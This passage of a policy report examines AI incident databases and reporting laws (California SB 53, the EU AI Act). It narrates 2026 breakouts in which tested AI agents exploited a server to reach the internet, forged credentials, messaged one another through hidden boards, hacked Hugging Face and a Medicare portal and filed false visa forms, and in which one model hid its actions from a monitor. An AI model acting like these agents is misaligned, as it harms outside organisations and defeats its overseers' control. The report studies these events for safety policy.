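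In the case of the false tip about a murder in Philadelphia, the outcome to prevent was a detective acting on invented evidence. The spam filter that caught the email shouldn't count as a safeguard, because it stopped the tip only by luck. That leaves at most one safeguard, which is that a detective might have checked the story and found it false. The visa applications would probably get a lower grade, because they would still have had to pass the State Department's own checks, which exist to catch bad applications. The grade would be lower still if a network filter had blocked the model before it reached the live site, because both the filter and those checks would have been in place.

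The count doesn't require failure rates, and an outsider can check it if the developer describes its safeguards. But it is easy to inflate, since a developer can list a monitor that nobody has tested or an approval step that staff always click through. On paper, the tower at Texas City had a level display and a high-level alarm. A developer should therefore have to show that each safeguard it counts has recently stopped something, at least in a test.

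## Public AI incident databases: what news reports let through

Outsiders can count the safeguards left in an AI incident only if they hear about it, and most of what they hear comes from the news. Four public databases collect this coverage. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes how McGregor started it in 2018, on the model of aviation, because AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. The AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is similar. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by risk and severity.

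### Whether a near miss counts as an incident

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. A near miss can therefore enter the database as an incident. By contrast, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classifies an event as an AI incident if an AI system led to harm, and as an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm.

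The same event can therefore get different labels. In February 2026, a sepsis alert reportedly generated by AI nearly led staff to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids that may have been inappropriate, but a clinician intervened. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists this as Incident 1374, but under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard.

The OECD's hazard category also includes much more than near misses. The OECD gave the hazard label to a news article that warned of criminals using AI in cyberattacks but described no particular attack. An entry from December 2026 covers interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Anyone looking for near misses has to separate them from such warnings.

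AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm", but only if it "becomes public".

Under Atherton and McGregor's rule for the AI Incident Database, an event counts as near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The rule keeps out many routine events, but editors would usually also leave out a case where an agent gets past two built-in safeguards and the last one stops it. The nuclear regulator's method could give that same case a high score.

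In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor in September 2026 and removed duplicates. They found 2,872 incidents since 2016 in the first two databases combined, and another 6,129 only in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database had fewer than 1,700 entries at the time, so AIAAIC must have supplied well over 1,000 of the 2,872.

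| Database | Near misses | Where entries come from | Size | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Included as "near harm" | Public submissions and editors' searches, mostly of news | Entries numbered up to 1697 in September 2026 | None for the whole database |
| OECD monitor | Separate, among hazards | Automated search of news | At least 6,129 incidents, plus hazards | Language model, from up to three articles |
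| AIAAIC | Included if public | Public submissions, mostly of news | 905 in May 2024, well over 1,000 now | None |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AI Incident Database | AI Incident Database | 1,600 | Language model, from 1 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm |

The MIT tracker's scores run from "negligible" to "catastrophic". *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that in spot checks about 20% of incidents had a score one or two points away from a human's, which is a large error on a five-point scale. The scores also measure actual severity, so a near miss gets a low score however bad it could have been.

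### The threshold set by the news

None of the four databases has a formal severity threshold, and they contain many mild events. One entry is about a Tencent chatbot that insulted a user who wanted help with code. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) graded 307 AI Incident Database entries involving US-listed companies, rating 215 as limited, 50 as moderate and 42 as severe.

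Public AI incident databases have a hidden threshold because they collect entries from news reports. Someone outside the company has to notice the event, and a journalist has to find it interesting. The OECD's software starts with about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps around 10 as incidents or hazards, though the source page also gives a figure of 30. A language model decides which to keep, first from a summary and then from the articles. If the articles disagree about whether harm occurred, the event gets the most common label, so whether it counts as an incident or a hazard depends partly on how journalists wrote the story.

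Human editors depend on the news too. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's entries by May 2024, and that the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times were the most common sources. The database's coverage therefore also depends on where a few people look. In early 2026, Atherton searched news from the Balkans and found fake medical advertisements from 2024 that the database had missed.

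Few near misses seem to reach the databases through news reports. Researchers at Georgetown University have coded some entries as harm events, near misses or issues, but they had covered only 214 of more than 750 by 2024. Atherton's roundup allows a rough count. It covers 109 entries that editors added between February and April 2026 and describes 69 of them individually. Of those 69, only the sepsis alert is clearly a near miss. Some of the others may have hurt nobody, such as a deepfake that fooled no one, but in English hospitals 64% of graded incidents cause no harm, and the same share of the 69 would be 44. AI may differ from hospitals, but AI systems are very unlikely to cause harm almost every time they go wrong.

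In the same three months, editors added reports of coding agents deleting a company's production database, another organisation's infrastructure and backups, a user's entire drive, and 15 years of family photos. Cases where an agent deletes one file and the user restores it a minute later are presumably far more common, but they are missing from the databases because no newspaper would report them.

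None of the 69 events happened in a developer's tests. The closest case was a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service that reportedly involved Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool. Failures in testing, including the agent breakouts of 2026, usually leave evidence only in the developer's logs, so they reach a news-based database only if the developer or a victim makes them public.

McGregor hoped companies would share their own incident records, but eight years later few do. McGregor attributes this to their fear of lawsuits.

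### Issues, variants and missing facts

Editors file some reports as "issues", outside the main list, when the harm or near harm has yet to occur or be detected. The AI Incident Database's example is a study in which small changes to street signs fooled machine-learning software. Nobody had yet exploited the weakness, so it was not an incident. An issue is close to a hazard in the ordinary safety sense, and keeping it separate from near misses is an advantage over the OECD's system.

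Repeated events are harder to deal with. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that a popular chatbot with a small error rate can affect thousands of people in nearly the same way. Editors can treat a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

Some grouping of repeated failures is unavoidable. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026. If each image were counted as a separate incident, Grok would have produced more incidents in 16 minutes than the AI Incident Database has collected since it began. But grouping also hides how often a failure happens, and therefore whether it is becoming more common.

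Editors also need to know an incident's cause to recognise it as a variant, but news reports often leave the cause out. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that are unavailable, because the company hasn't published them, and facts that are unattainable, because the logs no longer exist or never did. Compulsory reporting would help with the first kind but not the second. Even with complete logs, an editor must judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues argue, correctly, that aviation and cybersecurity have collected useful reports despite similar uncertainty. However, aviation investigators can usually examine the wreckage, while the logs of an AI incident may not exist.

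The most useful evidence about incidents involving AI agents is often private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, the agent's written reasoning and details of the tools it used. Without these, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent deleted a database because it misunderstood the user, a malicious web page misled it or a tool returned the wrong information, and each cause has a different remedy.

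Some events don't have clear boundaries. In the Netherlands, tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one for each family, and note that nobody can say exactly when it began or ended.

### Could a reader have seen it coming?

Tesla's driver-assistance software has one of the longer series of entries, which makes it a useful test of whether the database can give early warning. In July 2021 the software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light (Incident 145). In November 2022 a Tesla that was allegedly driving itself braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a multi-car pile-up (Incident 434). In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new investigation after more than a dozen fatal accidents, which the database records as a single entry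 (Incident 711).

This looks like a mild case 16 months before a severe one, but only to someone who already knows about the tunnel. The two events may also have different causes. Paeth and colleagues use them to illustrate how causes can differ between Tesla accidents, and add that reports on such accidents often lack the technical details needed to determine the cause. The mistake about the moon also made the news because it was funny, and an equally dangerous mistake about a shadow on the road might not have been reported.

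NHTSA had a much better warning from Tesla owners, who can complain to it directly whether or not anyone was hurt. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into unexpected braking after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Most of those complaints would never have made a news story on their own. NHTSA did act on these mild cases, but not fast enough to prevent the tunnel pile-up, which happened while the investigation was still open.

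For other failures, the database can only record harm long after the event. In October 2024 a man in Zürich stabbed three five-year-old boys. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows an entry based on a news report from September 2026, when the charges revealed that the attacker had used ChatGPT in planning. The attack was front-page news, but the entry came nearly two years later because nobody outside the investigation had known that AI was involved.

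Even an entry added promptly may have no effect. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the database is meant mainly for product managers, risk officers and engineers. None of them has to read it or explain what they have done about an entry.

### Why counts are not rates

Booth reports that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that entries for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The number of entries is roughly the number of times people use AI, multiplied by the chance of harm per use and by the share of harms that reach the database. Nobody knows how often people use AI or what share of harms reach the database, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use.

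If database entries rise by 50% in a year, the harm per use of AI may have fallen or risen. It halved if people used AI three times as much and the database recorded the same share of harms. If use rose by only 20% and the recorded share fell by a tenth, harm per use went up by 39%. Atherton told Booth that the actual increase in entries partly reflects more media scrutiny. The searches of Balkan news would also have raised the count even if no new harm had occurred.

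Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same problem. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Deepfakes have become more common, but a fake advertisement works only if many people see it, so journalists can find it easily, whereas an agent's mistake in a company's private files may never become public. The OECD's monitor can also count a story more than once if it stays in the news, because it collects articles about an event for four days and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event.

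The incident databases are still useful as collections of cases. An engineer who is about to give a coding agent access to a production database can learn a lot from organisations that have already lost one. A single well-documented case is enough for that, even if the editors missed many others.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also tell investors about important risks and losses, so their filings might fill some of the gaps. To test this, Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 of 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's filings for the year after the incident.

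Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing that identified the event. Another 3 appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation. For 278, the company discussed the same type of technology or harm in general terms, but the passage matched both in only 84 of these cases. The remaining 22 had no related disclosure. Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents and found no missed disclosures.

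The incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost money or led to legal trouble. Zillow reported losing about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge for its self-driving car company, Cruise. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 limited ones. Severity made no detectable difference to disclosure, but these numbers are too small to rule one out.

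Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A wrongful arrest or a fake video may make no difference to the share price, so a company that leaves one out hasn't necessarily broken the law. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,901 incidents. Companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. A near miss is even less likely to appear in a filing, because it usually costs the company nothing.

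Financial filings can improve safety when the law specifies what they must include. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after mine operators had to disclose their safety records in their filings. Those operators had to report specified violations and deaths, whereas an AI company decides which of its incidents an investor would want to know about.

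## The 2026 agent breakouts and California's reporting threshold

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier AI models to report certain incidents, whether or not they matter to investors. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

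In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best known of the year's agent breakouts, in which AI agents being tested or used internally acted on outside systems without permission. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California judged the breach to be below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law.

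### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated computing environment to keep them off the internet.

According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software. They also used the server to leave one another messages, although they were supposed to work separately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped to investigate, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

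The agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have some. They used login details exposed on the internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers between 11 and 13 July, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

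Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it publicly disclosed their role the next day.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 gives four definitions of a critical safety incident, and an event has to meet only one of them. (A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model.)

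| Definition | Did the Hugging Face breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, because the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
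| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The agents did both at Hugging Face, but on a far smaller scale.

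The definition based on loss of control has no minimum level of injury. If an escaped agent took over a warehouse robot and broke someone's finger, the developer would have to report it. An agent that takes over 41 servers without hurting anyone doesn't meet that definition. Three of the four definitions therefore depend on actual severity, and only the one about deception can cover a near miss.

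It isn't clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They forged administrator credentials, which OpenAI's server accepted, and communicated through a channel that nobody had given them. But a court might want evidence that the agents misled people at the company, not just a server. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. The company could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off encourages this sort of behaviour.

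The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and says capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which suggests an increased risk. Breaking into a company that hosts datasets is still far less serious than killing 50 people, and nobody knows how much the breach raises the likelihood of such an event. The state's conclusion is defensible, but a developer that wanted to report the breach could easily have justified doing so.

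Another event may fit this definition better. A day before it disclosed its role in the breach, OpenAI reported that a separate model in internal use had deliberately obscured its actions to evade a monitor. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also reported this to California, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. They may learn a little from the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, but those will be anonymised.

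Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first wrote a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls. The Hugging Face breach would very likely have qualified. According to Pho, Wiener thinks it was a mistake to choose the narrower law.

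OpenAI also wants a stronger law, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stricter security standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the chief executive Darren Kimura, who points out that smaller competitors may find these measures harder to afford. That may be part of the appeal for OpenAI, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and monitoring matters at least as much as the reporting threshold.

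### The other breakouts

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. A firm called Irregular had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta confirmed in August, and Google in September, that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

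The table lists the events with the best-documented dates, in the order in which they happened.

| Event | When it happened | Who found or disclosed it | When outsiders knew | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic security test with an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | Public on 9 September, about 8 months later | Access to outside organisations' systems |
| Three more Anthropic security tests | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Victims from 27 July, public on 30 July, up to 4 months later | User data copied, records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems |
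| Anthropic visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, in late September | State Department on 8 October, public on 9 October, about 5 months after the first | 20 false applications, none processed |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Agency on 10 September, public on 24 September, 97 days later | Non-public files read, no known access to patient records |
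| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, within days | Public on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Internal data, credentials and private code taken |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25 to 28 July | The institute | Public on 4 August, a week later | None known |
| Agents probing Epoch AI's website | October | Epoch AI | Public by early December, at most about 2 months later | No private data accessed |

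In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then hacked a portal belonging to another, Services Australia. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

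The UK institute's agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two security challenges, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. In the last case in the table, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an evaluation by another company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events.

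None of these events appears to have met SB 53's definition, because none caused injury or catastrophic damage and there is little sign that the agents deceived their developers. US data breach laws would not have made the developers report them either. Those laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify the people affected, so the duty would fall on the victim rather than on the developer whose agent took the data. The victim would also have to notice the theft first. Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organisations, and the two it had managed to reach had not noticed.

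### Would an earlier report have helped?

Several breakouts preceded the one at Hugging Face, including Anthropic's first break-ins, the May visa application and the Medicare breach. Outside researchers have since found more. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces agents' use of a public web security service to get around restrictions back to at least 6 March. Those agents also tried three times to hack public data providers in May and June. The paper links at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

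However, these events went unreported mainly because Anthropic discovered them late, not because of the severity threshold. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic discovered its January break-in in August. The visa application from May surfaced only after the company had twice searched its records for break-ins. Nobody at Anthropic knew about any of these events before July, so even a threshold of zero would not have produced a report before then.

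OpenAI did have warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had created on the software server, and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders found agents using the server to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and told the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

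These were precursors in the strict sense, because they involved the same server and the same kind of behaviour as the breach. The research model behind most of the attack had been in training while agents had their first message board. But the people handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

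If the law had required OpenAI to report each of these warnings, the deadline would have determined whether a report arrived before the agents started breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The table compares SB 53's 15-day deadline with SB 1047's 72-hour deadline.

| Warning | Report due within 15 days | Report due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: message board and forbidden internet access | About 10 June | About 29 May |
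| 27 June: agents using the server as a route into the network | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: agents in control of the server | 20 July | 8 July |

Only the late May warning would certainly have reached the state in time under a 15-day reporting deadline. All three warnings would have under a 72-hour deadline, although the last would have left only three days to act. Lowering the severity threshold without shortening the deadline would therefore have achieved much less.

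Even a timely report might have changed nothing. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test. It may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law doesn't list other developers or likely victims as recipients, so Hugging Face might have heard nothing. The controllers at Reagan National Airport had the same problem, because the agency that received their warnings did not act on them.

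A reporting duty might have done more good inside OpenAI. To describe the events of 5 July to a regulator, someone would have had to find out how long agents had been misusing the server and who else had seen it. Those inquiries could have connected the two teams' observations before the tests restarted, although a busy company might also have filled in the form without making them.

Public disclosure would probably have helped other developers more. Anthropic found its first three cases within three days of OpenAI's announcement, after missing some of them for months. If OpenAI had published its observations in late May, Anthropic might have found its April cases in June. But news of agents leaving notes on a server would have been much less alarming than news of a break-in at a well-known company, and it might not have led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs.

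Even the alarming news had a limited effect. Organisations can learn of a danger in one kind of test and fail to look for it in another. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK institute began the tests in which agents misbehaved, with internet access deliberately switched on. It no longer gives agents this access by default. Anthropic's model submitted 19 of its 20 visa applications in August, after the company had disclosed its first break-ins and promised more monitoring. The events at Epoch AI followed in October.

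### A cause that the mild and severe cases share

Many of the year's breakouts began when an agent could not complete its task as intended and looked for another way. The visa model went to the real website because the practice copy had failed to load. The Medicare agent had already failed to get data elsewhere. In two of Anthropic's July cases, the models attacked real companies after having trouble reaching the fictional ones.

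The Hugging Face breach shows the pattern most clearly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the breach.

Anthropic later tested this cause by giving models a security task whose only solution lay outside the systems they were supposed to attack. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how well these simulated results carry over to real systems, but the results support the idea that tasks with no permitted solution are a hazard.

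A report in May about a harmless incident with a broken practice form could therefore have warned other developers about a cause of much worse events. This is better evidence for near-miss reporting than any count of incidents, but it is limited. Companies chose which cases to disclose, so the pattern may be less common among all breakouts than among the disclosed ones. No breakout has yet killed anyone, so nobody knows whether a catastrophe would begin with an impossible task.

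### The case for voluntary disclosure

An opponent of a wider reporting duty could argue that disclosure worked well without one. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the attack. Anthropic published a week after it started searching, and the UK institute published a week after its tests ended. All three took less than the 15 days SB 53 allows, and they disclosed publicly, whereas a report under the law goes to a state office that keeps it confidential.

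OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Redwood Research calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". METR accepted no payment, although it estimates it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to its own transcripts and permission to speak to employees about confidential matters.

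Anthropic has even published a correction that made it look worse. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A company's first account may be wrong, which is also a reason to be careful with very short deadlines. SB 53 sensibly lets developers amend their reports.

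But OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. OpenAI was also slow to give details at first. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the announcement that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

OpenAI took longer to notify victims when they had not noticed anything themselves. It had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email a day later. The news did not reach the prime minister's office until 19 September, so the Australian government also added some delay. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese criticised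 OpenAI's response.

The outside investigation also left out the observations from late May, the only warning that would have reached California in time under a 15-day deadline. According to METR (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, along with OpenAI's own investigation process. A regulator would have had an obvious reason to ask about the May observations.

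Other breakouts became public only because outsiders looked for them. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on a small German wiki. The researchers believe OpenAI had noticed the posts and said nothing. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found failed attempts by agents to hack the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. They found no sign that the agents had obtained anything that wasn't already public.

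Voluntary disclosure has therefore worked best when a victim already knew about the attack or the subject was in the news. It may also become less common if companies fear that it exposes them to lawsuits. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the breach, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state has every right to seek accountability, but it sued less than three months after OpenAI published a detailed account of the warnings it had missed.

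### New York, Illinois and the federal government

Other states have mostly followed California. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, originally defined reportable incidents much as SB 1047 had. Its definition covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met that definition, and OpenAI's loss of control over its server on 5 July might have too.

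New York replaced this definition with California's before its law took effect but kept a 72-hour deadline, so it will receive reports sooner than California, but of the same few events. Illinois also adopted California's general approach in SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists both states' frameworks as inspired by SB 53 and argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. If all three states keep California's definition, a breach like the one at Hugging Face could happen again without any of them requiring a report.

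The federal government has asked for much more, but with less legal force. President Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. Five days later, the White House demanded immediate disclosure. Cross describes the demand as covering unauthorised agent behaviour, which would include the visa applications and probably the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May. But the demand did not define an incident or set clear penalties.

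The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October define a "control incident" by whether an agent broke its operator's limits. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, and so does the takeover of OpenAI's server a week earlier. Under this definition, OpenAI would not have had to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone or how much they had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

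SB 53 could make a federal standard like this binding. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to reduce catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of California's. If it does, failing to meet that standard violates California law, even if the federal government treats the standard as voluntary. But a developer has little reason to choose a standard with a broader definition unless complying with it is easier in some other way.

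## The EU AI Act: serious incidents and near-miss data

California judged the Hugging Face breach to be below its reporting threshold, but OpenAI did report the breach to the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report any "serious incident", which it defines by the harm that results. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes:

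- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The fundamental rights outcome is the broadest because it requires no injury or loss of property. A recruitment tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could qualify. The infrastructure outcome is narrower than it looks because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. A day-long power cut is serious but hardly irreversible, so it might count only if someone died or property was seriously damaged. DLA Piper notes that companies have widely criticised the definition's vague terms.

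However people interpret these terms, one of the four outcomes has to occur. The Act doesn't mention near misses at all.

### Two duties and their deadlines

The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps doctors diagnose patients, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those providers. None of the 2026 breakouts involved a recruitment tool or a medical device, so the duty in Article 55 is the relevant one.

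Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines. Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The table compares its deadlines with those in Article 73, which Latham & Watkins summarise.

| Outcome | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
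|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a disruption of infrastructure, presumably because a disruption can spread before the authorities hear about it. Under the Code, the deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A company that takes eight months to notice a break-in can therefore still report it on time, as it can in California.

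Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A few days before, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will have little practical effect before those dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, although the AI Office couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026.

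The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The Commission gives early detection of risks as one purpose of reporting, but this fits poorly with a definition that requires harm, because a report made after someone is harmed can only protect later victims. Another stated purpose is accountability, which tends to interfere with learning.

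The final guidance could clarify some of the vague terms for high-risk systems. But the draft explicitly excludes the duty under Article 55, as Freshfields points out, so it doesn't define a serious incident for developers of the most capable models.

### What "indirectly" adds

AI often causes harm through a person who relies on it, and the word "indirectly" brings such cases into the definition. In February 2026, for example, the sepsis alert nearly led staff to give fluids to a dialysis patient. If the patient had been in an EU hospital and had died after a nurse gave the fluids, the alert would have indirectly led to the death. The fact that the nurse made the final decision would not have excused the provider from reporting it.

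In fact, a clinician intervened and the patient came to no harm, so the Act would not have required a report, even though the software made the same mistake as in the hypothetical case where the patient was harmed. The word "indirectly" allows a longer chain of causes, but it must still end in harm.

Indirect harm is also harder to recognise. US hospital staff already do not report most harm from medical care. For an AI incident to be reported, they would also have to trace the harm to software, and the company that sold the software would have to hear about it.

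### Near misses in the Code of Practice

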